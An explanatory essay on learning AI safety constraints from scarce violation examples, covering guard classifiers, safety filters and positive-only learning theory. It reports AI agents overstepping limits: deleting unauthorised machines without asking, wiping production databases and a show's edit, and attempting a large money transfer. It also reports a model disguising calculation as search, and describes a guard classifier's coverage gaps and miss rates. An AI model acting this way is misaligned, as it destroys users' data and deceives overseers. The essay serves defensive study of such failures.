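# Teaching an AI what it must never do without examples of it being done

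## Safety constraints that are learned, and why examples of breaking them are scarce

A safety constraint is a rule about what an AI system must not do. Engineers can write some constraints directly as code. For example, a payment program can refuse any transfer above a fixed sum, and a robot arm can stop when a sensor detects that it is too close to a wall. Other constraints are harder to code. Most people can recognise a threat or a reckless deletion, but nobody can fully define either in terms a computer could check. For such rules, developers use a *learned constraint*, which means they collect examples, fit a model to them, and let the model judge new cases.

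A *permitted example* is a recorded case of acceptable behaviour, and a *violation example* is a real or made-up case of behaviour the constraint forbids. (Learning theory calls permitted examples "positive", while papers on harm detectors call them "negative".) Normal operation produces many permitted examples. Violation examples are scarcer, and for the gravest rules a developer may not be able to get any.

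Suppose an AI agent maintains a company's servers, which includes deleting old databases, and its owners give it one absolute rule: never destroy data that nobody can restore. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes something close to a breach of this rule inside OpenAI. A user authorised an agent to delete three virtual machines, numbered 1 to 3, but the agent could not find them under those names. Without asking, it turned to machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, killed the processes running there and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be gone.

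### Three places to put a learned constraint

A *guard classifier* is a separate model that reads an AI system's inputs or outputs and flags or blocks the forbidden ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. The classifier checks shell commands and most other actions, but not file reads or edits inside the project folder, which version control can reverse. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's commentary, so the agent cannot persuade it to allow a bad command. A fast first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage reasons about whatever the first one flagged. People wrote the more than twenty block rules in ordinary English, and a language model uses judgement learned in training to decide what counts as breaking one.

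Developers can also put the constraint into training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many actions, and training strengthens the ones that score well. A learned penalty, or a reward model fitted to human judgements, lowers the score when the model does something forbidden. After training, no checker remains, and the constraint exists only as a tendency in the trained agent. OpenAI had noticed that its Codex coding agents were more likely to attempt destructive commands when they encountered a user's edits. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company therefore trained the model alongside a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone.

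On a robot, a filter can sit between the controller and the motors. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built one for the rule that a robot arm must not spill an open bag of sweets. It relies on a *world model*, a learned simulator that predicts what would happen after a sequence of actions. A classifier fitted to labelled camera images gives each state $z$ a score $\ell(z)$, which is below zero if sweets are already on the table. That score alone would come too late, since a robot that has yanked the bag upwards will spill it whatever it does next. The filter therefore uses a second score:

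$$V(z)=\min\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\}$$

Here $z'$ is the state that the world model predicts after action $a$. $V$ is below zero if the robot has failed or if every available action ends in failure. When the controller proposes an action whose predicted $V$ is below a small threshold, the filter replaces it with the safest action it can find.

Nakamura and colleagues also compared a filter with a training penalty in a simulated task where the robot lifts a green block from between two red ones. A controller trained with a penalty for toppling still knocked over a red block in 36% of 50 runs. Adding the filter reduced this to 20%, a clear improvement but still far from never knocking one over.

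### Why code is not enough

A coded rule falls short for the server agent because the text of a command does not show whether anyone can undo it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets out three requirements for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state must exist, whoever is acting must already have the authority to write it back, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. All three depend on the circumstances in which the command runs. One agent deleted 48,000 files after mishandling Windows junctions, which are links that make one folder stand in for another (SC Media UK, *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*).

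In April 2026 an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental firms. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* explains that the backups were deleted too because they were on the same storage volume. The company eventually got the data back, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*. Until then, nobody could have labelled the incident with confidence as either permanent or recoverable data loss.

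Coded rules can still provide some of the protection. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 agent tools into five levels of reversibility, and their rules assign any unrecognised tool to the most severe level. But over 1,209 harmless recorded sessions, a gate based on these levels would have stopped for human approval about 1,900 times. The levels are also open to dispute. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, the resulting ratings matched those from the rules for only 75.

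### Why a boundary needs examples from both sides

A chart can show each deletion the server agent might make as a point, with hours since the last backup on the horizontal axis and the amount of data deleted on the vertical axis. If the company has a thousand permitted examples, all with backups less than six hours old and all under one gigabyte, they cluster in the lower left corner. One candidate constraint blocks a deletion if the backup is more than six hours old. Another uses a cutoff of 24 hours. A third ignores backups and blocks any deletion over a gigabyte. These three constraints, and a constraint that blocks nothing, all fit the thousand examples perfectly.

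Suppose there is also one violation example, a deletion of 100 megabytes with a backup 12 hours old. Of these candidates, only the six-hour line stops it. If an equally small deletion with a backup 9 hours old is permitted, the six-hour line is wrong too, and the boundary for deletions of this size must lie between 9 and 12 hours. A thousand typical permitted examples could not have narrowed it down this far, because they lie too far from the boundary. *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints* (Marco, Baumann and colleagues, 2020) uses the same method on a four-legged robot learning to jump. Its model takes a measurement from each successful jump and only a "failure" label from each failed one, and estimates the limit from both.

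A constraint that draws the line in the wrong place makes two kinds of error. A *miss* is a violation that it lets through, and a *false alarm* is permitted behaviour that it blocks or flags. Moving the line to reduce one usually increases the other, sometimes by much more. In the block-lifting task, Nakamura and colleagues tried a rival filter at two settings. The stricter setting cut the share of runs with toppled blocks from 28% to 22%, but raised the share in which the robot stayed safe without achieving anything from 4% to 70%. Anthropic's first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4%, but raised misses on real dangerous actions from 6.6% to 17%.

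Adjusting the line cannot fix a *coverage gap*, a kind of case that occurs in use but was missing from the training or test examples. A deletion like the one at PocketOS could land in the safe corner of the chart, with a recent backup and little data, because the chart has no axis for where the backup is stored. Robot filters have the same weakness. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) notes that a filter can distinguish only what the model's compressed picture of the scene preserves. A world model can also predict overly optimistic outcomes in situations unlike its training data (*out-of-distribution* situations). *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes filters that, for this reason, fail to prevent unseen failures and even some familiar ones.

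### Why violation examples are missing

The most obvious reason examples are scarce is that real violations do harm. Spilled sweets take only a minute to tidy up, so Nakamura and colleagues could stage 150 spills, along with 150 clean lifts and 1,000 runs of random motion. A robot's fall is more serious. In *A Learnable Safety Measure*, Heim, von Rohr and colleagues (2019) list lost time and damage to the robot and its surroundings, and recommend their method for failures that are "costly but not critical". Marco and colleagues set a similar limit on theirs. No company will deliberately repeat a failure like the PocketOS deletion to build a training set, since that deletion caused a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

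Some harm is also permanent, so nobody can rerun the experiment with one detail changed. An agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped the finished season of a television show weeks before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. A developer could get at most one log from that incident.

Other violations are rare. OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would break its harassment policy. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026) cites a rate of 0.019% from OpenAI's preview card for destructive behaviour by the same model in internal simulations. At that rate, 54,000 coding tasks would yield about ten cases. OpenAI ran a simulation of roughly that size for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Astra drew about half as many serious flags as Sol, so examples become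 scarcer as models behave better. The top severity level in OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.6 is for actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan, and only synthetic tests have ever triggered it.

Other examples are unavailable because they are secret or illegal to possess. Governments classify the details of nuclear weapons design, and possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime in most countries, whatever the purpose.

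Finally, some kinds of violation have not happened yet. According to OpenAI, "calculator hacking", in which a model used its web browsing tool to do arithmetic while appearing to search, began with GPT-5.1 Thinking, so examples collected before that model could not have included it.

### What rarity does to detection and testing

When violations are rare, most of the conversations that even a good detector flags can be false alarms. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day and 1 in 100,000 is a violation, for a total of 100. A guard classifier that catches 95% of violations finds 95 of them. If its false-alarm rate is 0.05%, an eighth of the rate Anthropic measured for its classifier, it also flags about 5,000 of the 9,999,900 permitted conversations. Only about 1 in 54 flags is then a real violation. Catching all 100 violations would hardly change that ratio, whereas a tenfold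 cut in false alarms would improve it to about 1 in 6.

By the same calculation, if someone used an automatic labeller with these error rates to gather examples of violations from ordinary traffic, about 98% of those examples would be permitted behaviour. OpenAI gives a related warning with its own estimates, that its automatic labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours.

The scarcity of violations hampers testing as much as training. If violations occur in 1 in 100,000 conversations, a random sample would need 10 million conversations to include about 100 of them. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 ordinary actions but misses on only 52 real dangerous ones, because an agent had to attempt each one in a real session and someone had to capture and label it. With so few cases, a measured miss rate of 17% is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%, and Anthropic tuned the first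 stage against the same 52 actions.

Outcomes can also mislead testers. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents know when not to act, includes a case in which models tried to transfer $5 million and only an insufficient balance stopped them. A tester who scored that case by its result would classify it as permitted behaviour.

Researchers can get around the scarcity of real examples by staging dangerous situations. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor showed 1,053 paid testers a permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command that never ran. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Staging produced a large sample without causing damage, but the sample includes only dangers the experimenters had already thought of.

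Developers therefore use substitutes, each based on an assumption about what the missing violations would look like. They fit models to permitted examples alone, or infer prohibitions from what people avoid and step in to stop. They simulate violations, or have language models write them from stated rules. They use stand-ins for restricted material. They also have people or other models attack a system until it breaks a rule, which is called *red teaming*.

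## What permitted examples alone can teach

The easiest way to handle missing violation examples is to learn from permitted examples alone. Mathematicians have studied this kind of learning since the 1960s, at first to understand how children learn grammar when adults rarely show them ungrammatical sentences. Whether it can work depends mostly on what shapes the boundary between permitted and forbidden behavior might take.

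### A guess that is too large never meets a contradiction

E. Mark Gold set out the problem in *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967). He uses "language" to mean any set of allowed items, so a set of permitted actions counts as one. The learner has a list of candidate sets, one of which is correct. It receives members of the correct set one at a time, in any order, and every member turns up eventually. After each example it guesses which set is correct, and nobody tells it whether the guess is right. It succeeds if, after some finite number of examples, it settles on the correct set for good.

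Suppose a company keeps its files in an endless series of folders numbered from 1. An agent may delete from folders 1 to $n$, but the learner does not know $n$. If the true limit is 20 and the learner guesses 10, a permitted deletion from folder 11 will eventually prove it wrong. If it guesses 50, no permitted deletion can prove it wrong, because all of them also fit the larger set. A careful learner therefore guesses the highest folder number it has seen so far, and is right once a deletion from folder $n$ appears.

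Gold showed that even a careful learner can still fail. This can happen when the list of candidates also includes a rule that lets the agent delete from any folder. An adversary who controls the order of the examples can show deletions from folder 1 until the learner guesses "folder 1 only", which it must eventually do because that rule could be the true one. The adversary then adds folder 2 until the learner guesses "folders 1 and 2", then folder 3, and so on. Every folder eventually appears, so the unlimited rule is the true one, but the learner keeps changing its guess and never settles on that rule.

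In *Inductive Inference of Formal Languages From Positive Data* (1980), Dana Angluin found the exact condition for learning a rule from permitted examples alone. Each candidate set needs a "tell-tale", a finite group of its members that no other candidate strictly inside it contains in full. Folder $n$ is a tell-tale for the rule "folders 1 to $n$". The unlimited rule has none, because any finite group of folders also fits under some limit. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas point out in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) that few interesting families of sets meet this condition.

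### Learning that is approximately right

Gold required an exact answer but set no limit on how many examples the learner could see before reaching it. A developer would usually accept a small error if they knew how many examples to collect. PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct", allows this. An ordinary PAC learner sees both positive and negative examples. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) defines the version with only positive examples as follows.

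Cases arise from an unknown distribution $D$, which includes permitted cases and violations. The true rule $h^*$ belongs to a known class $H$, such as all rectangles. The learner receives $n$ independent examples from the permitted part of $D$ and produces a rule $\hat h$. The class is learnable if, for every error $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, there is an $n$ that guarantees

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big(\hat h(x)\neq h^*(x)\big)\le\varepsilon$$

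with probability at least $1-\delta$, whatever $D$ and $h^*$ are. The error includes both misses and false alarms, although the learner has seen only the permitted side. (What this literature calls "false positives" are misses.)

### Permit only what every candidate permits

One strategy rules out misses altogether. Given a set $S$ of permitted examples, the learner finds every rule in the class that permits all of them, and then permits a new case only if all those rules do:

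$$\mathrm{CLOS}_H(S)=\bigcap_{h\in H,\ S\subseteq h}h$$

This is the *closure rule*. The true rule is one of the rules being intersected, so it permits everything the closure rule permits.

Suppose a robot arm carries an open bag of sweets safely when its grip force lies between two limits (too weak and the bag slips, too strong and it bursts) and the bag's height lies between two others. Nobody knows the four limits. On a chart of force against height, the permitted region is a rectangle, and the closure rule draws the tightest rectangle around the recorded safe carries. This rectangle lies inside the true one, so it correctly rules out every violation, as a University of Texas lecture for *CS 395T Computational Learning Theory* (2005) explains.

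The only possible errors are false alarms, in the frame between the two rectangles. To bound them, mark a strip along the inside of each of the true rectangle's four sides, just wide enough to hold a share $\varepsilon/4$ of permitted cases. If at least one example lands in each strip, the frame contains at most a share $\varepsilon$ of permitted cases. The chance that $m$ examples all miss a particular strip is $(1-\varepsilon/4)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m/4}$. The chance that they leave any of the four strips empty is therefore at most $4e^{-\varepsilon m/4}$. Setting this to at most $\delta$ gives

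$$m\ge\frac{4}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{4}{\delta}$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, about 1,750 safe carries are enough, and the robot never has to spill a sweet. A chart of deletions by backup age and size needs fewer examples if the only limits are a maximum age and a maximum size. There are then two unknown sides instead of four, and the same calculation gives about 740.

*PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) notes that violation examples have no influence on the closure rule, so adding them would not improve the result. In the deletion example, a permitted case with a 9-hour-old backup would move the line, but a violation with a 12-hour-old backup would not.

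The guarantee depends on two conditions, one for each kind of error. The limit on false alarms holds only while permitted cases keep coming from the same source as the examples. If the company switched from backups every six hours to nightly ones, the closure rule could start blocking most of the agent's legitimate deletions. It would still miss no forbidden deletions, provided the true boundary is a rectangle. The PocketOS deletion breaks this second condition because no rectangle on those two axes can account for where a backup is stored.

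### Where the closure rule breaks down

Suppose instead that the company tolerates an older backup when the deletion is small. The boundary on the chart is then a sloping straight line, and the permitted region is everything on one side of it, a *half-plane* rather than a rectangle. The closure of a set of examples is now the intersection of every half-plane that contains them all, which is the tightest convex polygon around them.

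If the permitted cases all lie on a circle, the polygon around the examples touches the circle only at the examples themselves. The closure rule then blocks every new permitted case, however many examples it is given. If the cases were spread evenly over the whole disc, the polygon would gradually fill it and false alarms would become rare. But a PAC guarantee has to hold for every distribution, including one confined to the circle.

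The usual measure of a class's complexity is its *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of points that rules in the class can divide into permitted and forbidden in every possible way. Half-planes can do this for three points at the corners of a triangle but not for any four points, so their VC dimension is 3. Rectangles with horizontal and vertical sides have a VC dimension of 4. Given both permitted and forbidden examples, a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

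Learning from permitted examples alone requires the intersections of rules in the class to have finite VC dimension, a result Ben-David and colleagues credit to a 1989 thesis by Mihály Gereb-Graus. Rectangles meet this condition because two overlapping rectangles intersect in another rectangle. Half-planes intersect in polygons with any number of sides, which can pick out any selection from any number of points on a circle, so their intersections have unbounded VC dimension and fail the condition.

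A cleverer learner would not help. Suppose there are a million points on the circle and a thousand permitted examples. If every point is permitted and equally common, a learner that blocks whatever it has not seen is wrong at least 99.9% of the time. If instead a line cuts off one forbidden point, and that violation makes up half of what happens in use, a learner that permits unseen points is wrong half the time. Unless the examples happen to include that point, they look the same in both cases, because permitted examples carry no information about how common violations are.

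Other classes of rules have the same problem as half-planes. *Linear Regression with Unknown Truncation Beyond Gaussian Features* (Kouridakis, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2026) notes that it affects rules that permit two separate intervals on a line, such as maintenance before 2 a.m. and after 4 a.m. Any gap between neighbouring examples might be the forbidden one, so the closure permits only exact repeats of the examples. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) gives an even simpler class, in which each rule permits either everything or everything except one case.

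| Form of the rule | VC dimension | What the closure rule permits | Learnable from permitted examples alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One interval | 2 | Everything between the lowest and highest example | Yes |
| Rectangle | 4 | The tightest rectangle around the examples | Yes |
| Half-plane | 3 | The tightest convex polygon around the examples | No |
| Up to two intervals | 4 | Only the examples themselves | No |
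| Everything, or everything but one of infinitely many cases | 1 | Only the examples themselves | No |

The last class has the lowest VC dimension in the table but still cannot be learned from permitted examples alone, so a simple rule is not necessarily easy to learn this way. For classes that contain their own intersections, *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) proves that the closure rule needs a number of examples proportional to $\frac{1}{\varepsilon}(d+\log\frac{1}{\delta})$, where $d$ is the VC dimension, and that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) applies the rule to a checker for language models' written step-by-step reasoning, where the learner never sees faulty reasoning.

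### When the learned rule must have a fixed form

Given examples from a half-plane, the closure rule outputs a polygon, which is not a half-plane. Some software can enforce only rules of a fixed form, so a developer may need a *proper* learner, one whose output always belongs to the class. This requirement does not change which classes are learnable from two-sided examples, but Ben-David and colleagues proved that it does when the learner sees only permitted examples. In that case, a class is properly learnable exactly when it has finite VC dimension and a property they call *uniform exterior separability*.

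The property concerns cases outside the closure, which the examples have not settled. For every tolerance $\eta$, there must be a number $M$ such that any set of examples has a list of $M$ rules from the class meeting two conditions. Every rule on the list fits the examples, and for each case outside the closure, at most a share $\eta$ of the list permits it. The learner then picks a rule from the list at random, so it is unlikely to permit any particular violation.

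Ben-David and colleagues illustrate this with a small class that works like the numbered folders. Each rule in the class permits folder 1 only, folder 2 only, or folders 1 and 2 plus one other. Many deletions from folders 1 and 2 imply that a third folder is permitted but don't show which one. The closure rule would permit only folders 1 and 2, which is not a rule in the class, so the proper learner adds a third folder, chosen at random from a large number $N$. The chance that it picks any particular wrong folder is at most $1/N$, so its expected error is tiny. The example disproves Balas Natarajan's 1987 conjecture that proper learning would work only for classes that contain their own intersections.

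For an absolute safety rule, this is a bad trade. The closure rule permits no forbidden folders here, while the proper learner almost certainly permits one. The average error is small only because the agent is unlikely to need that folder, but anyone who could read the finished rule would know which folder to use.

### Asking about cases that nobody has carried out

Leslie Valiant's 1984 paper is known as the origin of PAC learning, but Hanneke and colleagues point out that his original model was different. His learner received only permitted examples and had to avoid misses entirely, but it could also submit a description of any case and be told whether that case was permitted. In the server example, an engineer could judge a deletion from its description, without anyone running it.

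Such questions make some unlearnable classes learnable. Hanneke and colleagues give a method for half-planes and their equivalents in any number of dimensions. The number of questions it needs grows only with powers of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. A one-dimensional case shows why so few questions can be enough. If a 6-hour-old backup is fine and a 24-hour-old one is not, asking about the midpoint halves the range where the limit could lie. Ten questions narrow that range to about a minute, and the learner can then set its limit at the permitted end.

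They also proved that when there are infinitely many cases, asking questions does not help a learner tell whether everything is permitted or everything except one case. The learner could ask forever without reaching the forbidden case, and every answer would be "permitted". In practice, the person answering must also know the truth, and at first nobody knew it about the PocketOS deletion.

### Adding a source of unlabelled cases

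Learning was impossible in the circle example because the learner could not tell how common the cut-off point was. Unlabelled samples from $D$ can supply that information. In 1998, François Denis showed that with these samples, a learner can learn from permitted examples every class it could learn from two-sided ones. A developer rarely has such samples, especially before a system is in use.

Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, weakened the requirement. Their learner has permitted examples and unlabelled samples from a *reference distribution* $R$, which may differ from the distribution $D$ of real use. The two must satisfy a smoothness condition. For every set $A$ of cases,

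$$D(A)\le\frac{1}{\sigma}R(A)^{1/q}$$

for known constants $\sigma$ between 0 and 1 and $q\ge1$. When $q=1$, a kind of case that makes up 10% of real use must make up at least $\sigma$ times 10% of the reference samples. If half the reference samples come from real use and the rest are junk, the condition holds with $\sigma=1/2$. A larger $q$ is more forgiving. With $q=2$ and $\sigma=1$, a kind of case that makes up 1% of use needs only a 0.01% share of the reference.

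Under this condition, Lee and colleagues proved that every class of finite VC dimension $d$ is learnable, including half-planes and pairs of intervals. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of samples grows as

$$\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{(\varepsilon\sigma)^{2q}}$$

The required sample size therefore depends heavily on the quality of the reference. For a 1% error with $\sigma=1/2$, the denominator multiplies the sample size by 40,000 when $q=1$ and by 1.6 billion when $q=2$. These figures are upper limits on what the method needs. When $q=1$ and the reference also does not overstate any kind of case too much, the sample size grows as $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$.

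The method looks for a rule that permits as few reference samples as possible while permitting nearly all the permitted examples. On the circle, if half of real use is the cut-off violation, that point appears often in the reference and never among the permitted examples, so the learner blocks it. One round is not always enough, because the reference may include regions that never occur in use. Such a region contains no permitted examples, so it looks forbidden, and a rule chosen to exclude it may let in real violations elsewhere. Lee and colleagues therefore repeat the search about $1/\varepsilon$ times. Each round uses only reference samples from the region where the previous round offers no guarantee, and the final rule permits a case only if every round's rule does.

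The condition requires the reference to contain every kind of violation that matters, although nobody has to label them. Ordinary logs from a well-behaved server agent would not meet it, because they contain almost only permitted commands. A large collection of randomly generated commands, which nobody runs, might do better. Making the reference too broad does far less harm than leaving out a kind of case. In one application that Lee and colleagues discuss, finding genes that cause disease, the known disease genes come from specialised studies, while the unlabelled samples can come from all known genes. But if no reference sample could show a backup stored on the same volume as the data, the guarantee does not extend to deletions like the one at PocketOS. A developer who is unsure which of several sources is adequate can run the method on each and permit only what all the resulting rules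 permit. Lee and colleagues prove that this works if at least one source satisfies the condition.

Sometimes a learner can construct the reference. Kouridakis and colleagues study data that include only outcomes within some unknown range, as in an earnings study that recorded only people with low incomes. They assume that each outcome is a weighted sum of known features plus random noise of a known kind. This lets them construct a distribution close enough to that of all outcomes, recorded or not, and use it to learn which ranges are missing. Their method is also fast, whereas the general methods can take impractically long even with enough samples.

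A guarantee of 1% error is also too weak when violations are rare. If 1 case in 100,000 is a violation, a rule that permits everything meets that guarantee, with an error of only 0.001%. A reference source with a much higher share of violations solves this. The theorem covers any mix of cases that the reference represents well enough, including a hypothetical one in which half of all cases are violations. An error of 1% on that mix means at most 2% of its violations get through.

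### Detecting false statements from true ones

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) used Gold's framework in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* to study whether a detector could learn to recognise a model that hallucinates, meaning one that produces fluent but false statements. In their setup, $K$ is the set of true statements and $G$ is the set of statements the model can produce. The detector receives true statements one by one and can check whether any given statement belongs to $G$. It succeeds if it eventually settles on the right answer about whether $G$ contains anything outside $K$.

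They proved that this is possible exactly when Gold's learner could identify $K$. One direction is straightforward, because once a learner has identified $K$, the detector can go through all possible statements in order and look for one that is in $G$ but not in $K$.

Conversely, suppose someone has a working detector and wants to identify $K$. They can treat each candidate set as the output of a language model and run the detector on it. If a candidate lacks some true statement, an example it doesn't contain will eventually appear and rule it out. If a candidate contains all of $K$ and more, no example will rule it out, but the detector will eventually report that it hallucinates. The first candidate on the list to pass both tests is $K$. A working detector could therefore be used to solve the problem Gold's learner could not, so detection is at least as hard as identification.

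Detection is possible for the multiples of each whole number, because the greatest common divisor of the examples eventually identifies the true set. Their paper mistakenly gives this family as one for which detection is impossible, but the error doesn't affect the general theorem.

Labelled false statements make detection possible for every countable list of candidates. The proof assumes that the detector eventually receives every possible statement, marked true or false. The detector reports a hallucination as soon as it finds a false statement that the model can produce. Karbasi and colleagues see this result as support for training on human feedback. However, the proof sets no limit on how long detection takes, and they leave open how many labelled false statements a detector needs, so the theorem offers no guarantee to a developer who has only a few.

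A system that only has to behave acceptably has an easier task than a detector. In 2024, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan showed that for any countable list of candidate languages, as long as each is infinite, a generator can learn from valid examples alone to produce new valid statements. It does so by narrowing its range. Building on this result, Kalavasis and colleagues proved that for most lists, a broad class of generators that includes next-word predictors cannot also cover everything valid without sometimes producing something invalid. A generator that also learns from invalid examples can cover everything valid and avoid invalid statements. Like the generator that narrows its range, the closure rule gives up some permitted cases to avoid misses.

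### What real learners add

All these impossibility results concern worst cases or unlimited time. Gold's adversary chooses the order of the examples to mislead the learner. The PAC definition lets the worst distribution change each time the developer asks for more accuracy. Lee and colleagues call this overly pessimistic, because in practice the distribution stays the same while the data accumulate. A method that fails on points around a circle may work well on a developer's actual data.

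Many cognitive scientists read Gold's theorem as evidence that children must be born with knowledge of grammar. In *'Ideal learning' of natural language*, Chater and Vitányi reply with positive results for an idealised learner that favours the simplest explanation of its data. Permitted examples never contradict a rule that allows too much, but they can make it improbable. Suppose a candidate rule permits deletions over one gigabyte, and 1% of permitted deletions would be that large if the rule were true. The chance of seeing none that large in a thousand independent examples would then be about 1 in 23,000.

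That argument depends on the 1% figure, which the permitted examples cannot supply. Choosing examples at random is not enough to remove the obstacle, since Karbasi and colleagues note that their results also hold for randomly drawn data. The agent may also have had no reason to make large deletions, even if the rule allowed them.

A language model starts with far more information than any learner in these theorems. Its training text covers backups, storage volumes and lost databases, so even without labelled examples from the company, it could flag a backup on the same volume as the data as possibly worthless. But some of that text describes things going wrong, so the model isn't learning from permitted examples alone. Detectors without such information need another way to place the boundary between permitted and forbidden actions, and most assume that violations look unlike anything permitted.

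## Flagging whatever looks unlike permitted behaviour

A *one-class method* fits a model to permitted examples only, scores how unusual each new case is compared with them, and flags any case that scores above a threshold. It requires neither descriptions nor examples of violations. However, it assumes that violations look unusual and permitted behaviour does not, and permitted examples cannot test that assumption.

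### Drawing a boundary around the examples

Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues (2001), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, proposed the one-class support vector machine, which is still in common use. It maps each example $x_i$ to a point $\Phi(x_i)$ in a space with very many dimensions, and looks for a flat surface that separates these points from the origin by as wide a margin as possible. For $n$ examples it solves

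$$\min_{w,\rho,\xi}\ \tfrac12\|w\|^2-\rho+\frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^n\xi_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot\Phi(x_i)\ge\rho-\xi_i,\ \ \xi_i\ge 0$$

The direction $w$ and the offset $\rho$ define the surface. Each $\xi_i$ measures how far an example falls short of it, and is zero for examples beyond it. The setting $\nu$, between 0 and 1, controls how heavily the method penalises leaving examples out. The documentation for scikit-learn's widely used *sklearn.svm.OneClassSVM* describes $\nu$ as an upper bound on the fraction of training errors. With a thousand permitted deletions as training examples and $\nu=0.01$, at most ten fall short of the surface.

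The computer never has to work out $\Phi$, because the solution depends only on how similar pairs of cases are. A common measure of similarity is $k(x,x')=e^{-\gamma\|x-x'\|^2}$, which is 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The method flags a new case $x$ when

$$\sum_i\alpha_i\,k(x_i,x)<\rho$$

The optimisation sets the weights $\alpha_i$, which are zero for examples well inside the boundary. A case therefore passes if it is close enough to the examples that mark the edge of permitted behaviour.

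The setting $\gamma$ determines what counts as close. If it is too large, each permitted deletion sits in its own small region and the method blocks almost everything new. If it is too small, the regions merge into one that may include violations. Permitted examples held back from training can reveal regions that are too small, because the method flags those examples by mistake. They cannot reveal a region that is too large, for the same reason that Gold's learner never sees a contradiction after guessing too broadly.

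In *Package elki.outlier.svm*, the documentation for another implementation, Schubert warns that training treats the origin as the only counterexample, and describes results as "rather mixed". With the similarity measure above, the origin stands for a case that resembles nothing, whereas a real violation may closely resemble permitted behaviour. One variant of the method replaces the origin with the average of a second set of points, chosen as a guess at what violations might look like.

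### The made-up violations behind a density threshold

Setting $\nu$ to 1 gives every example the same weight, and the sum above becomes a standard estimate of how densely the examples cluster around $x$. Many one-class methods use such an estimate directly and flag any case whose density is below a threshold $\tau$. *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2005) showed that this is equivalent to ordinary classification against artificial violations, so these methods make an implicit guess about violations even though they appear to need none.

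Density is always relative to something, as in deletions per gigabyte or people per square mile. Here it is relative to a reference distribution $\mu$. Let $h(x)$ be how many times more common permitted cases are near $x$ than cases drawn from $\mu$. The detector flags $x$ when $h(x)$ is at or below a threshold $\tau$.

Now build a training set in which a share $1/(1+\tau)$ consists of permitted examples, and the remaining $\tau/(1+\tau)$ consists of artificial cases drawn from $\mu$ and labelled as violations. With $\tau=0.1$, there are ten permitted examples for each artificial case. Near $x$, the ratio of permitted to artificial cases is

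$$\frac{h(x)/(1+\tau)}{\tau/(1+\tau)}=\frac{h(x)}{\tau}$$

A classifier makes the fewest errors by labelling $x$ permitted when this ratio is above 1, or equivalently when $h(x)>\tau$. The density detector uses the same rule. In a related conference paper, *Density Level Detection is Classification*, Steinwart, Hush and Scovel built a support vector machine on this principle and compared it with the one-class version.

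The equivalence lets developers compare detectors without real violations, by measuring how well each separates held-out permitted examples from artificial cases drawn from the reference distribution $\mu$. The comparison is reliable only to the extent that these artificial cases resemble real violations. If violations follow a distribution $q$ and permitted cases follow $p$, the best detector for any given false-alarm rate flags the cases where $q(x)/p(x)$ is largest. A density detector uses $\mu$ in place of $q$, so it is ideal if violations follow $\mu$, but it can do worse than flagging at random if they cluster where permitted behaviour is most common.

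Even the choice of scale can change the reference, which is the implied guess about where violations lie. Suppose half of an agent's permitted deletions are between 1 and 10 megabytes, and the other half are between 100 megabytes and 1 gigabyte. On a linear scale, the range of small deletions is 100 times narrower, so their average density is 100 times higher and a density threshold flags large deletions first. On a logarithmic scale, the two ranges are equally wide and have the same average density.

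Random strings of characters, the obvious reference for text, are almost useless because nearly all of them are gibberish. A classifier can separate permitted commands from them just by recognising well-formed text.

### When unfamiliar data looks more likely

Deep density models can fail to flag unfamiliar images, although they once seemed promising for such complicated data. In 2018, Eric Nalisnick and co-authors trained these models on small photographs of animals and vehicles, and found that the models assigned higher density to photographs of house numbers than to the animals and vehicles. A threshold that flags low-density images would therefore have flagged the familiar photographs before the house numbers.

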